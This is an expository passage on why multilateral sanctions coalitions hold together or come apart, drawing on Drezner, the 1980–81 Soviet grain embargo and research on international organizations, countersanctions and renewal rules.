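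A reluctant partner's usefulness depends on the purpose of the sanctions. If the aim is to constrain the target, the partner's motives don't matter as long as it stops the goods. If the aim is to coerce, a target that knows the partner was paid or threatened may try to outlast the sanctions. Reluctant partners are least useful for signaling, because broad support makes it harder for a target to dismiss sanctions as the will of one powerful state only if the other governments appear sincere.

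A sender may recruit partners mainly with its own voters in mind. In October 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, said that Chinese and Russian support for UN sanctions on North Korea made the threat more powerful and credible. Walentek suggests that, because China had a poor record of enforcement, her real audience may have been American. A partner's vote in the Security Council is enough for that purpose, even if the partner then enforces the sanctions poorly.

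A lead state can sometimes coerce foreign companies even when it fails to coerce their governments. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996 penalized foreign firms that invested in Iran's energy industry. The European Union and Japan protested, but according to Drezner the law helped keep most foreign capital out of Iran. European governments had ordered firms to fulfill their pipeline contracts in 1982, but governments have a much harder time ordering a company to make a new investment when it could lose its American business as a result.

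## How sanctions coalitions come apart

Drezner compares keeping a joint sanctions agreement to a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each state would gain by selling to the target while the others don't.

### Smugglers and governments

Sanctions busting by private firms can go on while their government still officially takes part, whereas backsliding is the government's own decision.

Sanctions busting badly weakened the UN sanctions on Yugoslavia. The Security Council banned trade in May 1992 and acknowledged six months later that the ban was not working. It then tightened enforcement, with customs inspectors in Macedonia, a maritime exclusion zone and a freeze on Serbian assets. Oil still got through, and in a typical week more than a thousand trucks passed between Macedonia and Serbia. Even Albania, which was not friendly to the Serbs, could not stop the traffic across its border.

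Drezner thinks sanctions busting and backsliding need different remedies. Thousands of firms could profit from busting, and some always will, so inspectors can at best make smuggling expensive. Far fewer governments can backslide, but each watches the others, and a government that expects its partners to leave has a reason to leave before them. So to prevent backsliding, the coalition has to influence what its members expect of one another.

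Busting can also lead to backsliding. Smuggling enriches people outside the state's control, and a government that cannot stop the trade may decide to legalize it. Legitimate exporters also want the trade legalized, and each year they can argue more persuasively that the sanctions have not changed the target's behavior. They can find allies among other exporters and among opponents of close cooperation with the primary sender.

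### Why success makes a coalition fragile

The more countries withhold a product from the target, the more the target will pay for it. The standard textbook model of competing exporters shows how quickly the temptation can grow. Suppose six identical exporters, each in a different country, sell to the target. If one of the six stops, each of the remaining five earns 1.36 times its usual profit. If three stop, the others earn 3.06 times as much, and if five stop, the last one earns 12.25 times as much. A government that leaves a complete coalition therefore gives its exporter a far larger prize than one that leaves a small coalition. (The prize is smaller if the target can find substitutes or the exporter cannot expand its output.)

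Drezner gives two more reasons why governments are tempted to leave large coalitions. Cheating is harder to detect when there are many members, and each member contributes less to the total pressure, so a government can tell itself that its own trade will make little difference.

Members could threaten to punish anyone who leaves, but carrying out the threat means losing trade with a second country, perhaps a friendly one, and may not bring that country back. A primary sender that has staked its reputation on the threat might follow through anyway, as Martin argued, but a group of reluctant secondary senders probably would not. Drezner concludes that inducements are the only way to make leaving less attractive, but members that see a waverer rewarded may start to waver themselves.

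A target that expects a coalition to collapse has a reason to wait. Suppose that conceding would do the target 25 units of harm and that the coalition's sanctions do 10 units a year. If the target expects the coalition to collapse after two years, it expects only 20 units of harm from waiting, so it holds out. A single sender whose sanctions do only 6 units a year gets the concession if the target expects them to last five years, because waiting would then do 30 units of harm. This reasoning underlies Drezner's claim that ad hoc coalitions do worse than unilateral sanctions, which his regressions support. Waiting can also help bring about the collapse, because every month without a concession strengthens the exporters' case against the sanctions.

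### How one departure becomes five

A cascade occurs when one member's departure leads others to leave. Drezner derives the idea from Martin's finding that governments are more likely to join sanctions when others do. If that finding is right, each departure should make the remaining members more likely to leave.

A simple threshold model shows how one departure can break up a coalition. Suppose six states, A to F, impose sanctions together. A is the primary sender and will continue even alone. B stays only if at least two others take part, C needs three, D four, and E and F five each. While all six take part, each state has five partners and none wants to leave. If the target buys F off, E has only four partners and leaves too. D, C and B then leave in turn as each falls below its threshold, until only A remains.

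| States still taking part | Partners each one has | Next to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 4 | E, which needs 5 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | D, which needs 4 |
| A, B, C | 2 | C, which needs 3 |
| A, B | 1 | B, which needs 2 |
| A | 0 | Nobody |

By paying one state, the target has removed five from the coalition. Counting members the day before would have given no warning, because the coalition was still full.

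Now suppose each remaining state can tolerate one more absence, so B needs only one partner, C two, D three and E four. When F leaves, E still has the four partners it needs, so it stays and the cascade never starts. This small change in the members' resolve reduces the coalition's losses from five states to one.

In the more tolerant coalition, it also matters who leaves next. If the target pays E to leave, the other four stay. But if it pays B to leave, E is left with three partners and leaves too, followed by D, left with two, and then C, left with one. Losing a committed member can therefore do much more damage than losing a reluctant one. In the original coalition, the departure of any state from B to F would have led all the others except A to leave, so the target could pay whichever was cheapest.

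The model treats thresholds as fixed and assumes that every state knows who is taking part. Real governments have to guess, so a false rumor that F is leaving could make E leave. Researchers also cannot observe thresholds directly, so it is hard to tell a cascade from several governments leaving for the same reason.

### The grain embargo, 1980–81

In October 1979 the United States agreed to let the Soviet Union buy up to 25 million tons of wheat and corn over the following year. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and on 4 January 1980 President Carter stopped all sales beyond the 8 million tons a year that an earlier agreement guaranteed. This denied the Soviet Union 17 million tons of grain after a very poor harvest.

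Officials from the other main grain exporters, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, met the Americans in Washington on 12 January. According to the CIA's *USSR* (1981), a declassified intelligence assessment, none of them agreed to reduce its own sales. They promised only not to replace the missing American grain, directly or indirectly, and the United States promised in return not to increase its sales to their traditional markets. When American officials later asked for specific ceilings, the exporters would commit themselves only to "traditional or historic levels", which in practice meant selling as much as in any previous year, or more.

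Sources disagree about whether Argentina ever joined the 1980 coalition to restrict grain sales to the Soviet Union. In Drezner's account, it took part in the pledge but dropped out a few days later, after the Soviet Union offered to pay 25% above the market price. Cochrane (1980), in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, records that Argentina dissented at the meeting where the pledge was made. The Department of Defense's *Talking Paper for the Secretary of Defense* (1980), written in May, adds that Argentina refused publicly but privately promised to limit its shipments. If Cochrane is right, Argentina did not backslide because it never joined, and the coalition lacked an essential supplier from the start.

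In April 1980 Argentina signed a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union. According to Cochrane, it covered 4 million tons of corn and sorghum and 500,000 tons of soybeans a year, beginning in 1981.

The Pentagon advised using more "carrot" than stick with Argentina. It suggested criticizing the military government's human rights record less in public and asking Congress for a special law to let Argentina buy American patrol aircraft and helicopters. It doubted that Argentina would make a public commitment without substantial changes in American policy, because refusing to join the embargo was popular there. A record in Foreign Relations of the United States (1980) shows that Secretary of State Edmund Muskie was still discussing grain shipments with Argentina's foreign minister that September.

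The United States also weakened the embargo. At first it barred American trading companies from selling other countries' grain to the Soviet Union, but it lifted that restriction in June. By July, Canada, Australia and the European Community had made new sales for the coming year. The United States then signed a grain agreement with China, which Canada and Australia considered a breach of its promise to stay out of their traditional markets.

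The CIA's figures show how each exporter's sales changed. They are in millions of tons, for years beginning in October:

| Exporter | Expected before the embargo, 1979–80 | Estimated actual, 1979–80 | Forecast, 1980–81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| European Community | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
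| Others | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 | 34.1 |

Canada and Australia had made the pledge, but they undermined the embargo as much as Argentina, which had openly refused. In the first year, the two together sold 3.3 million tons more than the CIA had expected before the embargo, slightly more than Argentina's extra 3 million.

Smuggling mattered much less than legal sales by other exporters, which replaced about half of the 17 million tons of grain withheld. The CIA's estimate included about 500,000 tons of American grain reaching the Soviet Union through third countries.

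The embargo still had some effect in its first year, since Soviet grain imports were more than 8 million tons lower than expected. In January 1980 American officials had estimated that the Soviet Union could replace 12 to 15 million tons if the other exporters refused to help, and 6 to 9 million if they cooperated. It replaced 8.6 million, which suggests that the pledge restrained them a little. But the CIA also doubted that congested Soviet ports could have handled much more grain, whoever offered it. (Drezner writes that the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons in 1980. This appears to be the total for the year to June 1980, and by Cochrane's figures more than half of that grain arrived before the embargo began.)

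By early 1981, Australia and the European Community were the only major exporters still trying to hold their grain sales to the Soviet Union at the previous year's level. Both planned to review that policy after Ronald Reagan became president on 20 January. The CIA expected Soviet ports to limit grain imports that year more than the embargo would.

In its last days, Carter's administration extended the embargo for another year, but its officials conceded that the decision was mostly symbolic, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. extends embargo*. Reagan ended the embargo on 24 April, as he had promised during his campaign. Moscow did not immediately switch back to American grain. *Reagan’s grain decision still mystifies*, a newspaper report from later that year, cites traders in Buenos Aires who said that the Soviet Union had since bought up to 700,000 more tonnes of Argentine corn and sorghum.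 The Christian Science Monitor's *Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner* forecast no drop in Soviet purchases from Argentina until at least 1986.

Drezner treats the episode as a cascade, and quotes the political scientist Robert Paarlberg's judgment that Argentina's commercial success led the others to reconsider their pledges. The order of events fits this account, but the pledge was so loose that Canada and Australia could sell more without openly breaking it, and the American deal with China gave them a grievance unrelated to Argentina. Their behavior in the first year looks more like the result of a weak agreement than a breach of it. Canada's larger sales in the second year are better evidence of backsliding.

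The American decision to end the embargo doesn't fit the threshold model well either, because the primary sender in the model never gives up. The United States had domestic reasons to give up. Cochrane, who thought the embargo had been a reasonable way to send a message, estimated that protecting farmers from its effects would cost taxpayers up to $1.5 billion, and he saw Midwestern opinion turn against it within months. A Soviet government that foresaw this could draw down its grain reserves for a year or two and make no concession over Afghanistan. *The Economics of Export Embargoes* (1987), a book on the case, found that expectations about how long an embargo will last matter to its success.

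The coalition was also hard to rebuild. When the United States considered new sanctions later in 1981, the CIA judged that only very heavy-handed Soviet involvement in Poland would unite the other exporters in an effective embargo.

### Staying in without enforcing

A government can also stop contributing without admitting it. Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon model this choice in *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2015). In their model, a government imposing sanctions wants the target to concede, but it also wants its own firms to keep their share of the target's market. If it enforces a ban strictly, foreign competitors take over the business and may keep it after the dispute ends. The government may therefore impose sanctions and deliberately enforce them weakly.

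Suppose, for illustration, that a concession is worth 20 to the sender and that strict enforcement would make it 20 percentage points more likely, an expected gain of 4. If strict enforcement would also lose the sender's firms business worth 6 to competitors abroad, the government does better to keep the ban in law but not look hard for violations. If the competitors' governments were enforcing their own bans, its firms might lose only 3, and strict enforcement would be worthwhile. Each government's enforcement thus depends on what it thinks the others are doing, just as membership does in the threshold model. Lax enforcement could cascade through the whole coalition without any member officially leaving.

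The argument also implies that the sender with the largest share of the target's market can do the most damage by withdrawing, but that its firms have the most to lose.

Bapat and Kwon tested their model on the TIES data and reported support for it. The test had to be indirect because TIES records how disputes ended, not how strictly governments enforced their sanctions. A result that fits underenforcement could also occur if the sender fully enforced its ban but the target found other suppliers.

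### What each member adds

The economic effect of a departure depends on who leaves. Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *Brothers in Arms* for the sanctions that Western governments and their partners imposed on Iran in 2012 and on Russia in 2014. They used trade data to estimate how much the sanctions had raised the cost of trade in each sector, then put those estimates into a model of the world economy and simulated coalitions with different members. They measured damage as the loss of welfare, which is roughly a country's real income.

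The actual coalitions reduced Iran's welfare by an estimated 1.9% and Russia's by 1.44%. If every country had imposed the same measures, the losses would have been 4.88% and 2.49% by the same estimates. The coalition against Iran therefore caused 39% of the loss that a global coalition would have caused, and the coalition against Russia caused 58%.

For each member, the researchers compared the damage it would do by imposing sanctions alone with the damage it adds as the last to join. The second figure is also the pressure that the coalition would lose if that member left and everyone else stayed:

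| Average per member | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss if the member acts alone | 0.0486% | 0.0359% |
| Extra loss if the member joins last | 0.0584% | 0.0402% |
| Member's own loss if it acts alone | 0.0197% | 0.1254% |
| Member's own loss if it joins last | 0.0226% | 0.1198% |

A member adds 20% more pressure on Iran, and 12% more on Russia, when all the others are already taking part, because the target has fewer places to redirect its trade. As members leave, each remaining member therefore adds less pressure and has more reason to leave too. But this effect is modest and could hardly produce thresholds as steep as those of states A to F, so a real cascade would have to depend mostly on politics and expectations.

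The bottom two rows give mixed support to the idea that a larger coalition is more tempting to leave. Sanctions on Iran cost a member about 15% more when all the others took part, because members competed for the same alternative oil supplies. Sanctions on Russia cost a member 4.5% less when all the others took part, because Russian exporters had fewer markets left and cut their prices, which benefited the countries that still bought from them. However, the model assumes perfectly competitive markets, so it leaves out premiums like the one the Soviet Union offered Argentina.

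Members also differ widely from the average. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Italy and Greece did the most damage to Iran, and all but Italy were also among the five members that lost the most. So most of the members with the strongest economic reason to leave were also those whose departure would have weakened the coalition most. Germany and the United States did the most damage to Russia, while Lithuania, Estonia, Ukraine, Latvia and Georgia lost the most. Estonia and Latvia added very little pressure relative to their own losses. The European Union, counted as one bloc, accounted for 78% of Russia's loss and 44% of Iran's.

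Members could even out these burdens by compensating one another. According to the German science news service idw, the 2024 version of the study estimated that equalizing the losses would have required payments of $591 million for the Iran sanctions and $4.8 billion for those on Russia. The 2023 version put the Iran figure at $2.9 billion, so these estimates are sensitive to the details of the model. The United States would have been the largest contributor.

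Of the countries outside the coalitions sanctioning Iran and Russia, China would have added the most by joining. Its participation would have raised Iran's loss by about 75% and Russia's by about 22%, while reducing China's welfare by only about 0.03% in either case. On these estimates, China stayed out mainly for political reasons. But Chowdhry and colleagues point out that Mahlstein and colleagues, using a different model, found that Chinese participation would add only marginally to Russia's losses and that China and its partners would lose significantly more.

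These simulations change one country's policy at a time and assume that no other member responds by leaving or weakening its measures, so they estimate only the direct economic effect of a departure. Argentina's extra 3 million tons equaled about a third of the grain that the Soviet Union replaced in the first year of the embargo. If Paarlberg is right that Argentina's example also led Canada and Australia to show less restraint, its refusal weakened the embargo considerably more than its own sales did.

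## Whether international organizations hold coalitions together

A government that leads a sanctions effort often sacrifices a lot to win partners, through debt relief, aid or strained alliances. Scholars long assumed that partners were worth these sacrifices, but early statistical tests gave that assumption little support. Drezner counted at least four studies in which successful sanctions had the least cooperation among senders, and he knew of no test that had found a significant positive link between cooperation and success.

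Drezner ruled out the simplest explanation for the puzzle, that the HSE cooperation scores used in these tests were wrong. He checked the scores against trade figures and found that they track real cooperation. Together, the senders accounted for 20% of the target's trade where HSE recorded minor cooperation, 38% where it was modest and 56% where it was significant.

### Why partners might not help

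Drezner looked for problems between the primary sender and the target, among the senders, and after the senders had agreed to act.

Senders may look for partners mainly when a dispute is hard to win, in which case cooperation accompanies failure without causing it. The American sanctions on Iran that began in 1984 fit this pattern. The United States worked hard to recruit partners and persuaded Japan and its NATO allies to deny Iran advanced military and nuclear technology, but Iran still refused to concede on what it regarded as a core issue of sovereignty. If the pattern were general, cooperation should be greater in territorial disputes, between hostile governments and in long episodes. Drezner found no significant correlation between cooperation and any of these conditions.

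Another possibility is that the agreement that unites senders prevents them from compromising with the target. Primary senders often recruit partners by appealing to a principle they all accept. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States was worried about energy supplies, but it asked the UN to act against a violation of sovereignty. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two strategic islands. The coalition had to refuse, because accepting would have broken the principle its members had agreed on.

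International organizations exist partly to defend principles such as sovereignty, so they could make demands even more rigid. But Drezner found that a claim of violated sovereignty did not significantly raise the chance of institutional support once he controlled for other factors. Sanctions that involved such a claim did not last longer either.

That left enforcement, which can fail through sanctions busting or backsliding. Drezner concluded that the problem was backsliding. If busting were the main problem, an ad hoc coalition should hurt the target no more than a lone sender does, but the target's loss rose by about 0.7% of its national product with each step on HSE's four-point cooperation scale. Institutional support made no significant difference to this.

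### How a mandate could prevent backsliding

Drezner thinks international organizations make leaving a coalition less attractive, though he does not expect them to punish governments that leave. They can channel payments to wavering members, like the payments that went to Jordan, Turkey and other states bordering Iraq. Regular meetings let each government check that the others are keeping the sanctions in place. A mandate also gives leaders a reason to refuse exporters who want to resume trade.

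A government also has more to lose by defying an organization's mandate than by leaving an ad hoc coalition, because it damages not only the sanctions effort but also an organization it may need for other purposes. In the coadjustment game, a state earned 1 by joining its partner's sanctions and 2 by trading instead. If the state loses 1.5 in other benefits by defying a mandate, trading leaves it with only 0.5, and it does better to keep its sanctions.

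The target may then stop waiting for the coalition to collapse. In the earlier example, conceding would do the target 25 units of harm, and sanctions would do 10 units a year. The target held out because it expected the sanctions to last only two years. If a mandate convinces it that they will last three, holding out would do 30 units of harm, so it concedes.

### Working through Drezner's estimates

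To test this, Drezner used 110 HSE cases. He counted an organization as supporting sanctions if it called for them or enforced them, and found such support in only 24 of the relevant episodes. He scored the target's concessions from 0 to 4, giving more credit for concessions on major demands than on minor ones.

His ordered probit regression combines the various factors into an index. The higher the index, the more likely a large concession. Leaving out his control variables, it is:

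index = −0.594*C* − 1.396*S* + 0.915(*C* × *S*)

Here *C* is the cooperation score, from 1 (none) to 4 (significant), and *S* is 1 if an organization supports the sanctions and 0 if not. The last term lets the effect of cooperation depend on whether an organization supports the sanctions.

A lone sender without support has an index of −0.594. A full coalition with support has −2.376 − 1.396 + 3.660 = −0.112, which is 0.48 higher than the lone sender's index. With support but only minor cooperation, the index is −1.188 − 1.396 + 1.830 = −0.754, which is 0.16 lower than the lone sender's.

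The table gives each combination's difference from a lone sender without support. It also gives the probabilities these differences imply, assuming the lone sender has a 30% chance of winning a concession of a given size.

| Cooperation | Index, no support | Chance | Index, with support | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | −0.48 | 16% |
| Minor | −0.59 | 13% | −0.16 | 25% |
| Modest | −1.19 | 4% | +0.16 | 36% |
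| Significant | −1.78 | 1% | +0.48 | 48% |

On these estimates, partners help only if an organization backs the sanctions, and even then only if cooperation is at least modest. Without that backing, each additional step of cooperation lowers the index. The regression holds the target's losses constant, although broader coalitions usually increase them. Counting those extra losses would add about 0.15 to the index for each step, which offsets only a quarter of the 0.59 that an ad hoc coalition loses.

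The estimates are much less certain than they appear in the table. The coefficient on cooperation is significant at the 1% level and the interaction at the 5% level, but the coefficient on support is not significant. When Drezner replaced concession size with HSE's policy result score, the interaction narrowly missed significance. The advantage of a full coalition with support depends on all three coefficients, and their separate significance levels are not enough to calculate its margin of error.

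There were also very few large ad hoc coalitions. Drezner's figures on the target's losses make it possible to work out roughly how many. Where cooperation was modest, the average loss was 2.08% of national product, made up of an average of 2.35% with institutional support and 1.00% without. These figures fit together only if 12 of the 15 cases had support. The same arithmetic for the other levels gives:

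| Cooperation | Cases without support | Cases with support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 |
| Minor | 21 | 3 |
| Modest | 3 | 12 |
| Significant | 3 | 7 |

(The right-hand column adds up to 23 rather than 24, perhaps because the samples differ slightly.) Only about six ad hoc coalitions went beyond minor cooperation. The finding that ad hoc coalitions do worse than lone senders therefore rests largely on 21 cases in which the partners had promised little more than verbal support, and so had few commitments to break.

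Drezner also never observes backsliding. HSE's scores reflect partners' initial commitment, and he infers from the target's concessions that some partners later left, or that the target expected them to. The same pattern could appear if senders formed ad hoc coalitions mainly when they had failed to get a mandate, perhaps because the target had powerful allies. Drezner's regression controls for outside help to the target, but only as a yes-or-no variable.

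### Many senders with many demands

In 2002, Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan proposed a different explanation, which Walentek summarizes. They argued that what matters is how many demands the senders make. If they make only one, the senders may disagree about how far the target should go, but they all want it to move in the same direction. If they make several, the target can play them off against each other.

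Suppose three senders decide by majority vote, and the target is willing to make only one of three concessions:

| Sender | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | End missile tests | Free prisoners | Stop arming rebels |
| B | Free prisoners | Stop arming rebels | End missile tests |
| C | Stop arming rebels | End missile tests | Free prisoners |

Suppose countries A, B and C jointly impose sanctions and demand that the target end its missile tests. The target can offer to stop arming rebels instead, which B and C prefer. But A and B would rather it freed prisoners than stopped arming rebels, and A and C would rather it ended missile tests than freed prisoners, which brings the coalition back to its original demand. The chaos theorem in voting theory shows that majorities can cycle like this in most disputes over more than one issue. An organization can break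 the cycle if its procedures settle the demand and make it hard to reopen.

Miers and Morgan therefore expected multilateral sanctions to work better than unilateral ones when there was a single demand. When there were several, they expected multilateral sanctions to work better only if an organization coordinated them.

Bapat and Morgan, in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009), tested this explanation and two others on 888 cases from an early version of TIES. To their surprise, multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, which removed the puzzle that the explanations were meant to solve. The number of issues and the involvement of an organization still mattered as Miers and Morgan had predicted. Walentek adds that the advantage of multilateral sanctions was clearest in security disputes and held in the later, larger version of TIES. But he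 warns that few of the multilateral cases involved several issues, so a handful of coding errors could have produced the result for that group.

HSE and TIES include such different disputes and score success so differently that neither result refutes the other. Other studies do not settle the matter. Bapat and colleagues list two that found more success with multilateral cooperation, one that found no effect, and Drezner's negative result.

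Their own analysis of the TIES data, in which they tested every combination of factors, suggests why. Having several senders made no systematic difference to success, but the involvement of an international organization was robustly associated with success whether they looked at threats, imposed sanctions or both together. Severe costs to the target were the only other factor with such a robust association.

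The link with organizations remained in regressions that included the target's costs, which suggests that organizations do more than increase the economic damage. Drezner's results suggest the same. However, Bapat and colleagues tested each factor only by itself, while Drezner's theory and that of Miers and Morgan both concern combinations, such as many senders with an organization's support. A factor that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can have no effect on average.

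### Small organizations and large ones

These tests treat a UN mandate and the support of a small regional body as the same thing. Bryan Early and Robert Spice argued that an organization becomes less able to restrain its members as it grows, so smaller organizations should be better at keeping members from becoming major sanctions busters.

In *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early reported that UN sanctions did not seem to deter potential spoilers, and he advised policymakers to seek the EU's support rather than the UN's. The UN coalition against Iraq is consistent with this finding, since it weakened during the 1990s even though its mandate remained in force.

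A small organization can stop most of its members' trade with the target and still leave most of the target's total trade untouched. If its members account for 40% of that trade and it stops 90% of their share, it stops 36% of the total. A large organization whose members account for 95% would stop 47.5% even if it stopped only half of their share. Members of small organizations may also share more interests, which would make them less inclined to trade with the target even without the organization.

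Weber and Schneider's data give less reason to prefer the EU, since the UN also appeared more successful than the United States.

### Protection against countersanctions

A target can also pressure a coalition by imposing sanctions in return. These countersanctions give each sender a new reason to leave, and the target can aim them at whichever member seems weakest.

In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens studied when targets retaliate, particularly against senders weaker than themselves. In 21% of the sanctions in TIES, the senders' combined economies were smaller than the target's. A stronger sender can deter retaliation by threatening to escalate. A weaker one usually cannot, but Mertens argues that an organization's support can protect it. The target has to worry that other members will join in, and retaliation looks less justified when an apparently neutral body has endorsed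 the original sanctions.

TIES does not label countersanctions, so Mertens counted any sanctions that the target imposed on a sender within 365 days of the sender's own. His main model also takes account of threats that never led to sanctions, because weak senders may back down when they expect retaliation. It gives these chances of countersanctions:

| | Sender's economy over 100 times the target's | Sender's economy under a third of the target's |
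|---|---|---|
| No institutional support | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Institutional support | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Institutional support removes most of the risk for a weak sender but makes almost no difference to a very strong one, which already faces little risk. The Blavatnik School of Government reports the same main finding from the version published in *International Interactions*.

One of Mertens's examples is Saudi Arabia's dispute with Canada in 2018. After Canada criticized Saudi Arabia for detaining human rights activists, Saudi Arabia froze new trade and investment with Canada, although the Saudi economy was about half the size of Canada's. The Gulf Cooperation Council and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation publicly supported Saudi Arabia, and Canada did not impose countersanctions. Mertens acknowledges that nobody can know whether Canada would have retaliated without those statements of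 support.

The main model includes only 73 countersanctions, and some may have been unrelated to the original dispute. Mertens therefore also compared the same pairs of states over eleven years, which removes the influence of lasting features such as geography or an old rivalry. Institutional support still reduced the risk of countersanctions more for weaker senders, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant for a sender equal in size to its target.

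Mertens studied retaliation and did not test whether members left coalitions less often when they did not fear countersanctions, though it is reasonable to think they would.

### Did the organization do it?

International organizations usually endorse sanctions that many of their members already favor, so a coalition of committed governments might have held together without the endorsement.

A lead state can also pick the organization. In 1999 the United States went to NATO for a mandate to bomb Serbia because it risked defeat in the UN Security Council. The coalition held for three months despite domestic pressure in Greece and Italy, and a senior Yugoslav official later said that Belgrade had expected it to split within weeks. Drezner presents this as a sturdy coalition with institutional support. But the United States had chosen NATO because its members were more likely to agree, so the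 mandate may have been a result of their unity as much as a cause of it.

The order of events does little to show whether an organization's support leads governments to cooperate. Martin assumed that the support comes before governments decide to cooperate, but Drezner describes a primary sender lobbying foreign governments and their representatives in the organization as part of one effort.

Some evidence suggests that organizations have an effect of their own. The only clear predictor of institutional support that Drezner found was outside help to the target, which was more common in cases with support. Organizations therefore do not seem to have backed only the easy cases, though outside powers may have stepped in because an organization had acted. Walentek's results may also point to such an effect, since long membership helped lead states only if they had a poor record of keeping sanctions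 in place. If organizations merely endorsed coalitions that were already firm, membership should have helped reliable leaders at least as much. However, his study concerns how coalitions form, not how long they last.

Mertens addressed the problem by estimating the chances of institutional support and countersanctions together, which allows for unobserved causes that affect both. Support still reduced the risk of countersanctions. One variable he used to predict support was the number of organizations to which the sender belonged. This choice is debatable because a government with many memberships may also have many friends, who could deter retaliation without any organization's endorsement.

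Japan's position in 1993 and 1994 shows how a UN mandate might bring a reluctant state into a sanctions coalition. The United States wanted sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear program. Japan was reluctant to take part without UN backing, partly because Japanese political parties had embarrassing financial links to an organization of Korean residents. The political scientist Jennifer Lind argued that the domestic damage from confronting that group would be far smaller than the damage from affronting the UN. On her account, a mandate would have changed what Japan did without changing its view of North Korea. But the United States and North Korea reached an agreement in 1994, before the Security Council had imposed sanctions, so her argument was never tested.

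A better test would compare coalitions that won a mandate with equally committed ones that narrowly failed to get one, for instance because a single government vetoed it. If the coalitions with mandates kept their members longer, prior commitment could not easily explain the difference. This test would require a record of when each member left, which neither HSE nor TIES contains.

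## Renewal rules, vetoes and monitoring bodies

An organization's voting rules can decide how long its sanctions last. In the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a sanction has no end date, the Council needs a new resolution to lift it, so one permanent member can keep it in place even when the other 14 members want to lift it. If a sanction has an end date, the Council needs a new resolution to renew it, so one permanent member can make it lapse even when the other 14 want to keep it. The Council may have decided years earlier whether to set an end date.

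### Defaults at the United Nations

The UN Security Council needs nine votes to pass a resolution, including one that lifts sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. Any permanent member can therefore keep open-ended sanctions in force, a power the lawyer David Caron called a "reverse veto" in 1993. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) gives the example of the United States, which used this power after the Gulf War to stop the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq.

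The sanctions on Iraq led other governments to want time limits on sanctions. According to *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (Boon 2014), the United States and Britain worried that the Council would settle for much less than full compliance as a deadline approached. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend sanctions if the target had not complied. They did not mention that each of them could veto the extension. A Council working group spent more than two years on the question and reported in December 2003 that it could not agree.

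The Council has used both renewable and open-ended terms. Boon found that a renewable term of twelve months was the most common, especially for sanctions meant to manage civil wars. Sanctions over terrorism and nuclear proliferation have tended to be open-ended. Some newer resolutions commit the Council only to review the measures, which stay in force in the meantime.

A time limit ends a sanction only if someone is willing to let it lapse. In December 2003, the UN Security Council imposed a new set of sanctions on Liberia to support a peace agreement. Ten years later, most observers thought the sanctions had achieved their purpose, but the Council renewed them for another year and did not end the last of them until May 2016, because no permanent member cared enough to object. In August 2023, 13 members voted to renew travel bans and asset freezes on people who had obstructed Mali's peace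 agreement. Mali's military government wanted the sanctions to end, and Russia vetoed the renewal. They expired on 31 August.

Open-ended sanctions are therefore less likely to end because a member changes its mind, but they are harder to agree on. Galbraith points out that a permanent member with doubts may block a resolution that it could never undo, but accept the same resolution with a way to end it. Security Council Report (2026), a research organization that follows the Council's work, expects the veto to keep its current form for the foreseeable future.

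### Renewal in Brussels and Washington

The European Union's foreign policy rules require its 27 members to adopt sanctions unanimously, although an abstention does not block a decision. The EU's sanctions on Russia have always had an end date, so any member could threaten to block their renewal.

How often members must renew sanctions makes a large difference. Suppose each renewal has a 2% chance of failing. Sanctions with six-month terms need 19 renewals to last ten years, and have a 68% chance of doing so. With one-year terms they need nine renewals and the chance is 83%. With three-year terms they need only three, and it is 94%. (The real gain is probably smaller, since a government that has fewer opportunities to demand a concession may hold out longer for it.)

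In the United States, the president can impose most sanctions by executive order after declaring a national emergency. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a published notice. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

Congress originally reserved the power to end an emergency by its own vote. The Supreme Court ruled such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional in 1983, in a case Galbraith discusses. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so a president who wants to keep sanctions needs the support of only a little over a third of one chamber.

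A president can also end sanctions imposed by executive order by revoking the order, but only Congress can repeal a statute. When President Trump decided to lift sanctions on Syria in 2025, he revoked the executive orders behind the main program on 30 June. But the Caesar Act, a 2019 law that penalized foreigners who did business with the Syrian government, stayed in force until Congress repealed it in December. Until then, he could only waive it for 180 days at a time.

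Statutes can also outlive their purpose. In 1974 Congress denied normal trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia had opened its borders by the early 1990s, but Congress did not exempt it from the law until December 2012. Presidents let trade continue by certifying each year that Russia complied, so the restriction had almost no economic effect for about two decades.

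| Measure | If nobody acts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions with no end date | They continue | Nine Council members, if no permanent member vetoes |
| UN sanctions with an end date | They lapse | Any permanent member, by vetoing renewal |
| EU sanctions with an end date | They lapse | Any member state, by voting against renewal |
| US sanctions by executive order | The emergency behind them lapses after a year | The president, at any time |
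| US sanctions by statute | They usually continue | Congress, normally with the president's agreement |

Governments sometimes choose among these forms because they distrust their successors or each other. In 2017 many members of Congress feared that President Trump would lift the sanctions on Russia, so Congress wrote existing executive orders into law and required him to submit any major easing for its review.

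### Evidence from 399 cases

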